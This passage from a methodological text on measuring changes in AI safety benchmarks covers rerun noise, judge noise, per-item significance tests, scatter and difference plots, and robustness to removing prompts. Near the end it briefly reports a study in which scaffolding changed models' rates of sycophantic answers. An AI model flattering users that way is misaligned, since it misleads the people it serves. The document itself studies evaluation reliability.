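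In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with 200 maths problems. When they sent 64 requests at a time, an unchanged model's verdict differed between two runs on 16 problems, compared with four when they sent one request at a time. Batching was therefore the main cause, and the remaining four differences (2% of problems) may come from other customers' requests on the same server. In one example, two answers to a geometry problem are identical for 1,523 characters, then diverge mid-sentence. One gives the correct angle of 180 degrees and the other gives 120.

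Larger models show the effect too. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) ran 14 commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, twice on 294 questions at temperature zero. Of the 4,116 verdicts, 221 (5.4%) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, so average accuracy moved by only 0.2 points. Changes per model ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran refusal tests at temperature zero. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical from run to run, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts changed. The changes in the two directions again nearly cancelled out.

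Verdicts on some tasks are much steadier. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times on 150 tasks that required a correctly formatted tool call. For each model, the verdict changed at least once on only a few tasks (0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7%). Answer length seems to matter a great deal. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, found that verdicts on competition maths problems, which need long derivations, changed about 6% of the time when requests arrived in a different order, compared with at most 0.41% for multiple-choice questions with short answers. Each extra word is another chance for a near-tie, so verdicts on long agent transcripts probably change often too.

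Rane made the arithmetic independent of the batch by using a special mode of the serving software, which slowed the model by about 4%. The model then produced the same text on all 3,380 items after restarts and reorderings. When rerunning an unchanged model changes no verdicts, an evaluator can attribute every changed verdict to whatever differed between the two runs.

But a repeatable answer is still only one of those the model might give. A prompt with an unsafe rate of 0.3 at ordinary temperatures may get the same verdict every time at temperature zero, until an irrelevant edit to the model or the prompt reverses it. Chen and colleagues made harmless edits to their requests, such as collapsing extra spaces or adding a generic instruction to use the tools. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the item-level differences were typically 11 to 58 times as large as those between plain reruns.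 A floor of zero flips between reruns therefore shows that a later flip came from the change to the model, but it doesn't show that the prompt became more or less dangerous.

### Noise from the judge

The judge also adds noise. Larsen looked for prompts on which a model had given exactly the same answer five times, so that any disagreement between the labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. It ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

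A small random error rate matters because most prompts in a typical safety benchmark get safe answers. If a judge mislabels 2% of answers at random, then 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, of the prompts that the model always handles safely will change verdict between two runs. If the judge instead repeats the same mistakes on the same answers, those mistakes don't change verdicts between runs, but they do bias the unsafe rate.

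Scoring the same saved answers twice measures only part of the judge's noise, because it misses changes in verdict caused by differences in wording. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six judge models on about 350 safety prompts and found that paraphrasing or translating the material could change a judge's verdict. A rerun floor based on new answers captures both kinds of noise, provided the judge also runs a new scoring pass on them.

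Changing the judge between runs would be much worse than either. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of answers, but most of those were obvious refusals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Grading with code can avoid this problem. When Rane rescored 10,140 outputs with the same grading code, no verdict changed.

### An untrained model that seemed to lose abilities

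Xu and colleagues studied whether a model that trains on its own solutions to maths problems loses old abilities while gaining new ones. As a control, they compared the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, with itself. With one answer per problem at temperature zero, it appeared to lose nine of the 200 problems and gain six. Someone who didn't know the model was unchanged might have concluded that training had destroyed more abilities than it created.

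They also drew 128 answers to each problem in each run, at a temperature of 0.8. These showed that the single verdicts had little to do with ability. The model solved one of the nine "lost" problems in 89.8% of attempts in both runs, while its success rate on one of the six "gained" problems fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

Their replacement for the single verdict works as follows.

1. Draw $k = 128$ answers and calculate the share that are correct.
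2. Before training, label the problem solved if that share is at least one half.
3. After training, label it solved if the share is at least 0.59 and unsolved if it is below 0.41. In between, keep the previous label.

The middle band covers shares within two standard errors of one half, so its bounds are $\frac{1}{2} \pm 2\sqrt{1/(4k)}$. With this rule, the untrained model gained no problems and lost one out of 200. On a set of 1,163 problems chosen to be close to the model's limits, the share that changed label fell from 18.9% with single answers to 0.8%. About two thirds of that fall came from drawing 128 answers instead of one, and the rest came from the band. Without the band, the untrained model gained 44 problems and lost 39, whereas it gained four and lost five when Xu and colleagues used the band.

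Under the rule, a prompt whose unsafe rate rises from zero to 35% counts as unchanged because it stays on the same side of the band, even though a model that gives dangerous help a third of the time is not safe. Evaluators could address this by moving the band closer to zero or by comparing the two rates directly.

### A drop in refusals that came from too few prompts

Training a model on harmless material can weaken its refusals, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether their maths training had done this. In a first test with ten prompts, refusals fell by 10 points in a model trained on its own correct solutions, which agreed with earlier reports of such damage. They then ran a test with 50 prompts and four answers to each three times on the same stored model, and refusals fell by 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points.

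A second model was trained on whichever answers were most common among its own attempts. Three runs of the same 50-prompt test showed falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, though the model was identical each time. The 11.5-point fall was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 19.6 points, and a team that ran the test only once could easily have published it.

Fifty prompts were also too few to settle the question. The four answers to each prompt are not independent, and accounting for this raised the standard error from about 3.3 points to about 5. The smallest fall in refusals that the test could reliably detect was between 9 and 12 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points, so refusals could still have fallen enough to matter in practice. To find a smaller effect, they would need more prompts rather than more answers to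 the same ones.

### Why one rerun is not enough

The rerun floor is an estimate and can be too low by chance. Rane started an unchanged 4-billion-parameter model three times, and each pair of runs differed on between 25 and 62 of the 3,380 items. Rane also tried a rule that rejects an update if its churn exceeds the floor by more than half a percentage point. When the floor came from the two most similar runs, the rule rejected the third, although the model had not changed. Rane recommends at least three reruns, some with the requests in a different order. Real traffic never arrives in the same order twice, and reordering raised the floor from 1.38% to 1.72%.

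Rare events need more reruns than that. Xu and colleagues measured the share of previously unsolved problems (none correct in 128 attempts) that the model later solved at least twice. In their first comparison of the untrained model with itself, this happened on none of 25 problems, which suggested a floor of zero. Across every possible pair of their eleven runs of the untrained model, the average was 5.8%. An estimate from only four of those runs could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine runs to keep the estimate within two percentage points of 5.8%.

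These reruns may not require extra testing. A team that compares several safety methods may already test the unmodified model again alongside each one, and each of those tests counts as a rerun. The control should also go through as many rounds of testing as the modified models. On the 1,163-problem set, the untrained model gained four problems and lost five when Xu and colleagues tested it twice. When they tested it four times, as they had the trained models, the medians were ten gained and eight lost.

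### More answers or more items?

Answer noise also affects the average change, and an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between drawing more answers per item and adding new items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error. Write $\beta_i$ and $\alpha_i$ for item $i$'s true unsafe rates before and after the method. With $K$ answers per item in each run, the variance of the paired differences is

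$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha_i - \beta_i)}_{\text{item sampling}} + \frac{1}{K}\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta_i(1-\beta_i) + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\big]}_{\text{answer noise}}.$$

Dividing the variance by $N$ and taking the square root gives the paired standard error, as before. More answers per item shrink only the second term, while more items reduce the effect of both.

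In case B, whether drawing more answers per prompt reduces the standard error depends on what caused the churn. If the churn came entirely from noise, as in the 270-prompt example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.24, so the standard error falls from 2.2 points with one answer per prompt to 0.5 points with 20. If instead every prompt is always safe or always unsafe in each version, the second term is zero, and the standard error stays at 2.2 points however many answers the evaluator draws. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by rerunning the prompts, but not from a single answer per prompt.

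Wang measured both terms for thousands of model pairs. The figures below are typical of models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
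| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging help most when used together. Pairing removes the differences in difficulty between problems, and averaging then removes most of the remaining variation, because answer noise is usually the larger part of it at ordinary temperatures. Wang found exceptions at low temperature, and all the data concern correct answers rather than safe ones. Models refuse most harmful prompts every time, so the balance could differ for safety benchmarks.

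Many teams estimate answer noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores, which wastes information. In Wang's simulation with five runs of 100 items, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the spread of answers within each item. It also leaves out item-sampling noise, so it cannot support a claim about new prompts.

How an evaluator combines the answers also matters, and for paired differences the plain unsafe rate is better than a majority label or a rule that requires every answer to be safe. Larsen used the majority label over all 20 settings as the reference for Llama 3.1 8B. One answer matched it for 92.5% of prompts, three for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same 20 answers. A majority label also hides unsafe answers, since a prompt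 with 9 unsafe answers out of 20 would be labelled safe. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on 110 tasks, credits a task only if all five attempts are safe. This catches occasional failures but makes item-level comparisons noisier. A task with an unsafe rate of 0.1 passes 59% of the time, so two rounds of five attempts on an unchanged agent disagree 48% of the time.

### Testing each item separately

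With several answers per item, an evaluator can ask which items changed. Cacioli borrows the *reliable change index* from clinical psychology, which divides an item's change by a standard error and calls the change reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. By this standard, comparing single answers to the Llama questions worked badly. The comparison showed 329 apparent changes, 83 of which were not reliable, and missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes.

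Those figures are rough because Cacioli uses the same standard error for every question. That error is small because most questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, so a difference of two answers out of ten counts as reliable. A question with a 50% success rate would show a difference that large half the time even if nothing had changed.

Xu and colleagues use *Fisher's exact test* on each item, which avoids this problem. Take 20 answers before the safety method and 20 after. If the method did nothing, the unsafe answers among the 40 are equally likely to fall in either group, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If there are 11 unsafe answers and all of them came after the method, the two-sided p-value is

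$$p = 2 \times \binom{20}{11} \Big/ \binom{40}{11} \approx 0.00015.$$

Testing 200 items at the usual 5% level could produce up to ten false alarms on average even if the method did nothing. The Bonferroni correction would limit the chance of any false alarms, but it would miss many real changes. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains a less strict alternative, which is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which has three steps.

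1. Sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $iq/M$, where $q$ is the false discovery rate that the evaluator will accept, such as 0.05.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which the p-value is no greater than this limit, and flag that item and every item with a smaller p-value.

With 200 items and $q = 0.05$, if only one item changes, its p-value must be at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025. A change from 0 to 11 unsafe answers out of 20 meets that limit, but a change from 0 to 10 gives a p-value of 0.00044 and does not. The limit is looser when many items change together. If 14 items each went from 0 to 8 unsafe answers, the procedure would flag all of them.

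The test therefore often misses real increases in the unsafe rate. Even if a prompt's true unsafe rate rose from zero to 50%, it would produce 11 or more unsafe answers out of 20 only 41% of the time, so an unflagged prompt may well have become more dangerous. More answers help considerably. With 100 in each run, a lone prompt needs 13 unsafe answers after the method to be flagged, or 13% instead of 55%.

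Pooling several runs of the unmodified model also helps. Xu and colleagues tested only for increases, with 128 answers after training. Pooling all eleven baseline runs instead of using one reduced the number of correct answers needed to flag a previously unsolved problem from seven to two. To check for false alarms, they treated each baseline run in turn as if it came after training, and the test flagged nothing in any of them.

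## How is a per-item scatter plot drawn and read?

A *per-item scatter plot* shows every prompt, including the many that individual tests don't flag as changed, so a reader can see whether the method changed results on most prompts a little or on a few prompts a lot.

### Drawing the plot

Each point is one prompt. Its horizontal position is $b_i$, the prompt's unsafe rate before the safety method, and its vertical position is $a_i$, the rate after. Both axes run from 0 to 1 on the same scale, and the diagonal line $a = b$ marks no change. Points below the diagonal are prompts that became safer, and points above it are prompts that became less safe. A point's vertical distance from the diagonal is the size of the paired difference.

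With one answer per prompt, every point lands on a corner of the plot. The 500 prompts of case B would appear as four dots: 350 prompts at the lower left (always safe), 70 at the lower right (repaired), 50 at the upper left (regressed) and 30 at the upper right (always unsafe). Almost any other counts would produce the same four dots, so a two-by-two table of counts is better than a plot.

Sampling several answers per prompt spreads the points over a grid. Eight answers per run allow 81 positions, and twenty allow 441. Many prompts still share a position, especially at the lower left, because models refuse most harmful prompts every time. Two fixes are common. *Jitter* moves each point by a small random amount, less than half a grid step, so that overlapping points appear as a clump. *Density shading* colours each small region by the number of prompts in it, preferably on a logarithmic scale,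 because otherwise the crowded corner makes the rest of the plot look empty.

Colouring the points by type of request shows whether the prompts whose scores changed are of the same type. In Larsen's data, copyright requests got full compliance 45.9% of the time, so they would sit near the middle of the plot, where answers vary most from run to run. Without colour, a reader could wrongly conclude from their scatter that the safety method is erratic.

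A few colours, one per type of request, may be enough. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 81 models would refuse which of 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With a single refusal score per model, the lowest prediction error (log-loss) was 0.322. Using three scores per model, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text and copyright requests, reduced it to 0.258. Using seven scores, one per harm topic, gave 0.255, hardly any better. These results concern differences between models rather than changes to one model, but they suggest starting with three colours.

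The evaluator should choose the categories before looking at the plot. Wright and Stone (1999) give the same advice in *Identifying Item Bias*, a guide to finding unfair exam questions. They warn that an analyst with no prior expectation will mistake chance results for lasting effects. Larsen sorted prompts by keyword afterwards, and 292 of the 876 matched no category.

The plot also needs a band around the diagonal to show how far points stray when nothing has changed. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) measure every subject twice in the same way and expect 95% of the differences to be less than two standard deviations, which gives a band of constant width. Unsafe rates need a lens-shaped band, because answer noise is greatest at a rate of 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1. With 20 answers per run, the band extends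 about 0.31 above and below the diagonal at its widest point. The width should depend on the prompt's average rate over both runs. If it depended on the first run alone, it would be zero for a prompt with no unsafe answers in that run, and one unsafe answer in the second run would look like a real change.

### Three patterns with the same average

Suppose 200 prompts have a mean unsafe rate of 0.20 before a safety method and 0.14 after it. Three patterns could produce this drop from the same baseline rates. In the *uniform* pattern, every prompt falls by 0.06. In the *concentrated* pattern, 12 prompts fall from 1 to 0 and the rest stay where they were. In the *mixed* pattern, 30 prompts fall by 0.8 and 20 rise by 0.6.

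| Number of prompts | Before | After: uniform | After: concentrated | After: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **Mean** | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Without noise, the points in the uniform pattern lie on a line parallel to the diagonal and 0.06 below it. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, that gap is 6 millimetres, which is easy to miss, and noise makes it harder to see. With 50 answers per run, about seven of the 170 prompts that start at 0.08 would land above the diagonal by chance, and most of the others would lie inside the noise band. Hardly any point is convincing on its own, but far more fall below the diagonal than above it.

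The concentrated pattern appears to show almost no change. Of the 200 points, 188 lie on the diagonal and the other 12 lie in the lower right corner, where they would print as one dot without jitter.

In the mixed pattern, three clumps of points lie off the diagonal. Two are far below it, at (1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0). The third, made up of the 20 regressed prompts, is well above it near the left edge, at (0.08, 0.68). An evaluator should read those 20 prompts first, since the model used to handle them safely 92% of the time.

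A correlation coefficient is a poor summary of these plots. As Bland and Altman point out, it measures how close the points are to some straight line, which need not be the diagonal. In the uniform pattern, the correlation between the before and after rates is exactly 1, although every prompt changed. Bland and Altman also advise against adding a regression line.

### Floors and ceilings

A prompt's unsafe rate can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a prompt that starts at either limit can change in only one direction. If a method works well, many points lie along the bottom edge, though the true unsafe rates of those prompts may still differ. A prompt with a true unsafe rate of 5% gives 20 safe answers out of 20 about 36% of the time, which puts it on the bottom edge alongside perfectly safe prompts.

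On an easy benchmark, nearly all the points start in the lower left corner. Stewart and colleagues examined four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and found that models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on three of them. On such a dataset, a safety method can lower a typical model's average unsafe rate by at most 8 percentage points, but could raise it by much more. A method that produces a few points above the diagonal and none below might therefore still repair many prompts on a harder benchmark.

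### Plotting the difference against the mean

Most points cluster along the diagonal, so most of a scatter plot is empty and small changes are hard to see. To solve this, Bland and Altman plot the difference $a_i - b_i$ against the mean $(a_i + b_i)/2$. In effect, this turns the scatter plot by 45 degrees, so that the diagonal becomes a horizontal line at zero, and stretches the vertical axis as needed.

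Bland and Altman demonstrate the rotated plot on two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. On the ordinary scatter plot, the readings for 17 people all look close to the diagonal, with a correlation of 0.94. The rotated plot clearly shows that the meters sometimes disagree by about 80 litres per minute, too much for clinical use. Bland and Altman add a line at the mean difference and two more, called the *limits of agreement*, at 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them should lie between the limits.

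On the rotated plot, the uniform pattern is much easier to spot because it forms a horizontal row of points at −0.06. The 12 repaired prompts of the concentrated pattern are at (0.5, −1). All possible points lie within a diamond, because a prompt whose average rate is near 0 or 1 cannot have changed much.

Limits of agreement can mislead here because changes in unsafe rates are often far from normally distributed. For the concentrated pattern, the limits would run from −0.53 to +0.41, although no prompt got worse. They are probably more useful for comparing two judges that grade the same answers on a fine scale. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses them to check whether one exam grader consistently gives higher marks than another.

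### Why plotting change against the baseline misleads

A plot with the baseline rate $b_i$ on the horizontal axis and the change $a_i - b_i$ on the vertical axis does not reliably show whether the method helped most on the prompts where the model was worst. Regression to the mean would make the plot slope downwards even if the method did nothing, because chance variation in the baseline run affects both axes.

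If the two runs have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the covariance between the change and the baseline is $-(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and the standard deviation of the change is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Corr}(a-b,\; b) = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

If the two runs are unrelated, the correlation between change and baseline is −0.71. In the earlier example of an unchanged model, 270 prompts have an unsafe rate of one third and 230 are always safe. Two runs with one answer per prompt then have a correlation of 0.19, and the correlation between change and baseline is −0.64. This looks like strong evidence that a method works best on the worst prompts, even though the model did not change.

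Bland and Altman (1995) demonstrate the problem in *Comparing methods of measurement*, using blood pressure readings from the arm and the finger of 200 people. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading. Both correlations were statistically significant, so the same data supported opposite conclusions. In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) report that the same error made many drug trials seem to show that blood pressure drugs were more potent in patients with very high pressure, and that the relationship disappeared under a better analysis.

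A similar problem affects Larsen's plot of each prompt's stability (the share of its answers with the most common label) against its compliance rate. The correlations ranged from −0.47 to −0.70, and Larsen concludes that models answer borderline requests inconsistently. But if a model complies with a prompt 30% of the time, the prompt's stability cannot exceed 70%, so part of the correlation follows from the definitions.

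The traditional remedy, which the statistician Oldham argued for in the 1960s, is to relate the change to the average of the two measurements, as the rotated plot does. That correlation is zero whenever the two runs have equal variance, so a slope means that the variance changed. For unsafe rates, though, the variance can change simply because rates cannot fall below zero. With one verdict per prompt, lowering the average from 0.20 to 0.14 always reduces the variance from 0.16 to 0.12, whichever prompts improved, and the rotated plot then slopes downwards too. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, note that Oldham did not consider scales with a limit. They also show that such a relationship can be real. Researchers had disputed whether stroke patients with worse impairment really recover more,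 and Goldsmith and colleagues found a link in several datasets that the artefact could not explain.

Running the baseline twice is a cleaner fix, as it was for choosing failed prompts. One run is used to calculate the change, and the other is plotted on the horizontal axis. Chiolero and colleagues warn that this method makes a real relationship look weaker than it is, because the second run is noisy too. Expressing the change as a percentage of the baseline does not help, as *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) explains. The percentage is also undefined for a prompt that starts at zero.

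In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) measured how much a shared baseline can affect the correlation between gains. Duan tested whether 18 trained versions of two small maths models tended to improve on the same problems. When the gains of two versions were measured from the same baseline answers, the correlation was 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other. With separate baseline answers, it fell to 0.37 and 0.28. Some of the fall is probably because the separate baselines used fewer answers.

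### Prompts that move differently from the rest

Exam designers use a related plot, the *delta plot*, to find questions that are unusually hard for one group of people. William Angoff introduced it in the 1970s, and Magis and Facon (2014) describe the steps in *deltaPlotR*.

1. For each question and each group, take the share $p$ of correct answers and convert it to $\Delta = 4z + 13$, where $z$ is the point on the standard normal distribution that a share $1-p$ of values fall below. Harder questions get higher values.
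2. Plot each question as a point, with one group's $\Delta$ on each axis, and draw the long axis of the resulting cloud.
3. Flag every question whose perpendicular distance from that axis exceeds a threshold, traditionally 1.5.

If one group is better overall, the whole cloud of points shifts away from the diagonal, but that shift alone is not a reason to flag any question. A question is flagged when it departs from the general trend, a pattern psychologists call *differential item functioning*. In one of Wright and Stone's examples, two arithmetic questions departed from the trend when second-graders were compared with third-graders. Both required borrowing in subtraction, which many of the younger pupils had not yet learned.

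For a safety method, the two versions of the model take the place of the two groups, and the plot shows which prompts changed differently from most others. It cannot replace the ordinary scatter plot, because a method that made every prompt worse by the same amount on the $\Delta$ scale would produce no flags. The scale also gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.08 to 0.02 is 2.6 units, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 is only 0.8, so a uniform fall of 0.06 across prompts would not look uniform on this scale.

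A prompt with no unsafe answers has an infinite $\Delta$. Magis and Facon's software can either replace a rate of 0 with 0.001 or add one imaginary safe answer and one imaginary unsafe answer. The choice can change which prompts are flagged. If a prompt goes from 0 to 1 unsafe answers out of 20 and the long axis is the diagonal, its distance from the axis is 4.1 with the first rule and 1.0 with the second, so only the first rule flags it. This is a serious weakness because most prompts in a safety benchmark are at or near zero. Güngör and Demir (2025), in *Angoff'un Dönüştürülmüş Madde Güçlükleri Yöntemi'nin değişen madde fonksiyonu belirlemede*, recommend the delta plot only for limited screening and say that it works best when the groups have similar average scores, a condition that an effective safety method would violate.

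Flags need interpretation in any case. They can be very common. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a different test flagged an average of 48.3% of the maths questions when it compared models' results in English and another language. Flags can also come from a crude comparison. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench and flagged a handful of prompts on which models with the same overall refusal score behaved differently. Most of these flags disappeared when the researchers matched the models on separate scores for each type of request.

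### Significance, importance and cause

A reader cannot determine significance from a scatter plot alone, partly because the plot does not show which prompts share a template. All the points also look equally important unless the judge grades severity and the evaluator draws larger points for more severe harms.

A point's position also doesn't show why it moved, since either training or rewording the judge's instructions could move it. Even when training is the cause, another training run might move different prompts. In Duan's data, sampling noise accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in one version's gains, while the part shared with other versions accounted for 28% to 36%. Most of the variation was therefore specific to one version, so a problem could move well outside the noise band in one version but not in the next. Duan's versions came from different groups with different training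 methods, so repeated runs of one method would probably agree more.

### Heatmaps for many versions

An evaluator has to compare several versions to see which changes recur. Scatter plots soon become impractical for this, because ten versions make 45 pairs. A heatmap shows all the versions at once, with a row for each prompt, a column for each version and darker cells for higher unsafe rates. An entirely dark row marks a prompt that no version handles safely, and a single dark cell in a pale row marks a failure specific to one version.

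Wang drew heatmaps of this kind for correct answers, sorting the questions from easiest to hardest and the models by overall accuracy. Models with similar accuracy tended to succeed on the same questions. The pattern was clear on a maths benchmark with about 1,000 answers per question, and noisier but still visible on a programming benchmark with only one answer per question. With repeated answers, Wang could also see that weak models occasionally solved most of the questions they usually failed. Sorting the rows can create an apparent pattern because prompts with unlucky answers gather at one end, so it is safer to set the order with a separate run.

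A heatmap of paired differences can also show that the same change affects models in opposite ways. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with software that splits a task into pieces and gives them to separate copies of the model. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4. Averaging the two models would have shown a rise of only 1 point.

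With hundreds of versions, even a heatmap is hard to read. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) instead places 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions on one map. The closer a model is to a question, the more likely the model is to answer it correctly, after allowing for the model's overall ability and the question's difficulty. Two models differed by only seven correct answers overall, but one did better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Some models' accuracy also depended on which answer option was correct, so two models can be far apart on the map because of this sensitivity rather than a difference in ability.

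## Is the gain spread over many items or concentrated on a few?

An evaluator can see how widely a method's effect is spread by studying only the paired differences. Jarmak notes that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, a few large reversals, or a trade in which each system solves different tasks. The three 200-prompt patterns match these possibilities: a fall of 0.06 on every prompt (uniform), 12 complete repairs (concentrated), and 30 large falls partly offset by 20 rises (mixed).

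### Displaying the differences

A histogram is the simplest display. With 20 answers per run, every difference is a multiple of 0.05, so the bar width should be too. Other widths produce gaps and spikes that look like real structure.

A cumulative curve doesn't require choosing a bar width. For each value $x$, it shows the share of prompts whose difference is at most $x$. The share that got worse by more than 0.1 is one minus the height of the curve at 0.1.

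A sorted bar chart has one bar per prompt, ordered from the largest improvement to the largest deterioration. The net gain is the total length of the bars below zero (improvements) minus the total length of the bars above zero (deteriorations), so a reader can see how much of the gain comes from a few prompts.

The table gives the main summary figures for the three patterns, leaving out answer noise.

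| | Uniform | Concentrated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Median difference | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.06 and −0.06 | −1 and 0 | −0.8 and +0.6 |
| Prompts worse by more than 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0 | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| p-value (paired t-test) | – | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
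| Share of all improvement from the 12 most improved prompts | 6% | 100% | 40% |
| Fewest prompts whose removal erases the gain | impossible | 12 | 15 |

The concentrated and mixed patterns both give a significant result. The uniform pattern would too in practice, since answer noise with 20 answers per run would give it a standard error of about 0.5 points. The median is more informative about the shape of the distribution. When the mean is negative and the median is zero, at least half of the prompts did not improve.

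The share of prompts that got worse by more than a stated amount is probably the most useful single figure for safety, but noise inflates it. If an evaluator reran an unchanged model with the baseline rates of these patterns, again with 20 answers per run, about 15 of the 200 prompts would appear to get worse by more than 0.1 and about 15 to improve by as much. The concentrated pattern would show about as many false declines, even though its method made no prompts worse. Any curve or histogram of the differences should therefore appear alongside one for the differences between two runs of the unmodified model.

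### How much of the gain depends on a few prompts

The share of the improvement that comes from the most improved prompts should be calculated from the gross improvement, before subtracting the regressions. In the mixed pattern, the 30 improved prompts contribute a total fall of 24 (30 × 0.8), and the 20 regressed prompts offset 12 of that, leaving a net gain of 12. The improved prompts' share of the net gain would be 200%.

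Regression to the mean makes gains look more concentrated than they are. In the uniform pattern with 20 answers per run, the top 12 prompts would appear to supply about a fifth of the improvement, although their real share is 6%. To avoid this, the evaluator picks the top prompts using half of the answers from each run and measures their share with the other half.

Another measure is the smallest number of items whose removal would erase the gain. For a mean of paired differences, this number can be found by sorting the prompts by improvement and removing them, most improved first, until the mean reaches zero. In the concentrated pattern, this takes 12 prompts, or 6% of the benchmark. Removing prompts can't erase the uniform gain, because every prompt improved by 0.06.

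Removal counts are less informative when each item has one verdict before and one after, because the count then equals the number of repairs minus the number of regressions. In the 500-prompt example, this is 20 in both case A and case B.

It can also help to count how many prompts must be removed before the result loses significance. By the t-test, the number is nine in the concentrated pattern and only three in the mixed one. The mixed gain involves more prompts but is more fragile, because the regressions add so much to the standard error.

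The result on a very small benchmark can depend on a single item. In one of Jarmak's comparisons of coding agents, one configuration led by an average of 0.054 over five tasks, but its lead on one of those tasks was 0.300. Without that task, the other configuration would have been slightly ahead. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the difference on that task was exactly zero and the overall lead shrank to 0.0035.

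### Removing a little data from large studies

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) develops removal counts into a general check for statistical studies. For a regression, unlike a plain mean, it is hard to know which observations to remove, and trying every set of four out of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis.

1. Give every observation a weight of one and calculate how fast the result would change if that weight fell slightly.
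2. Rank the observations by this influence, and add up the largest influences in the chosen direction until the predicted change is big enough to overturn the conclusion.
3. Rerun the analysis without those observations to confirm that the conclusion really changes.

Their most striking example is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −$4.55 per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +$0.40, which is not very surprising because the original estimate was well within its margin of error. But removing 15 households, or 0.09% of the sample, changed it to +$7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant result in the opposite direction. Other studies were much less sensitive to removals, and some conclusions held even without 5% or 10% of the data.

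The standard error does not measure this sensitivity, because it shrinks as the sample grows and the effect of removing the most helpful 1% of observations does not. For normally distributed differences with standard deviation $\sigma$, Broderick and colleagues find that this removal shifts the mean by about $0.027\sigma$ at any sample size. A mean is significant if it exceeds $1.96\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, and this threshold equals the shift at about 5,400 items. On a larger benchmark, a significant gain may depend on 1% of the prompts. On a smaller one it usually won't, though the shift can reach the threshold at fewer than 400 items if the influential prompts are all extreme.

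A single item is less able to dominate the average in a safety benchmark than in profit data. A household's profit can be enormous, but a prompt's unsafe rate can change by at most 100 percentage points, so one prompt out of 200 can move the average by at most half a point. This limit no longer holds if the evaluator weights prompts by severity and gives a few of them very large weights.

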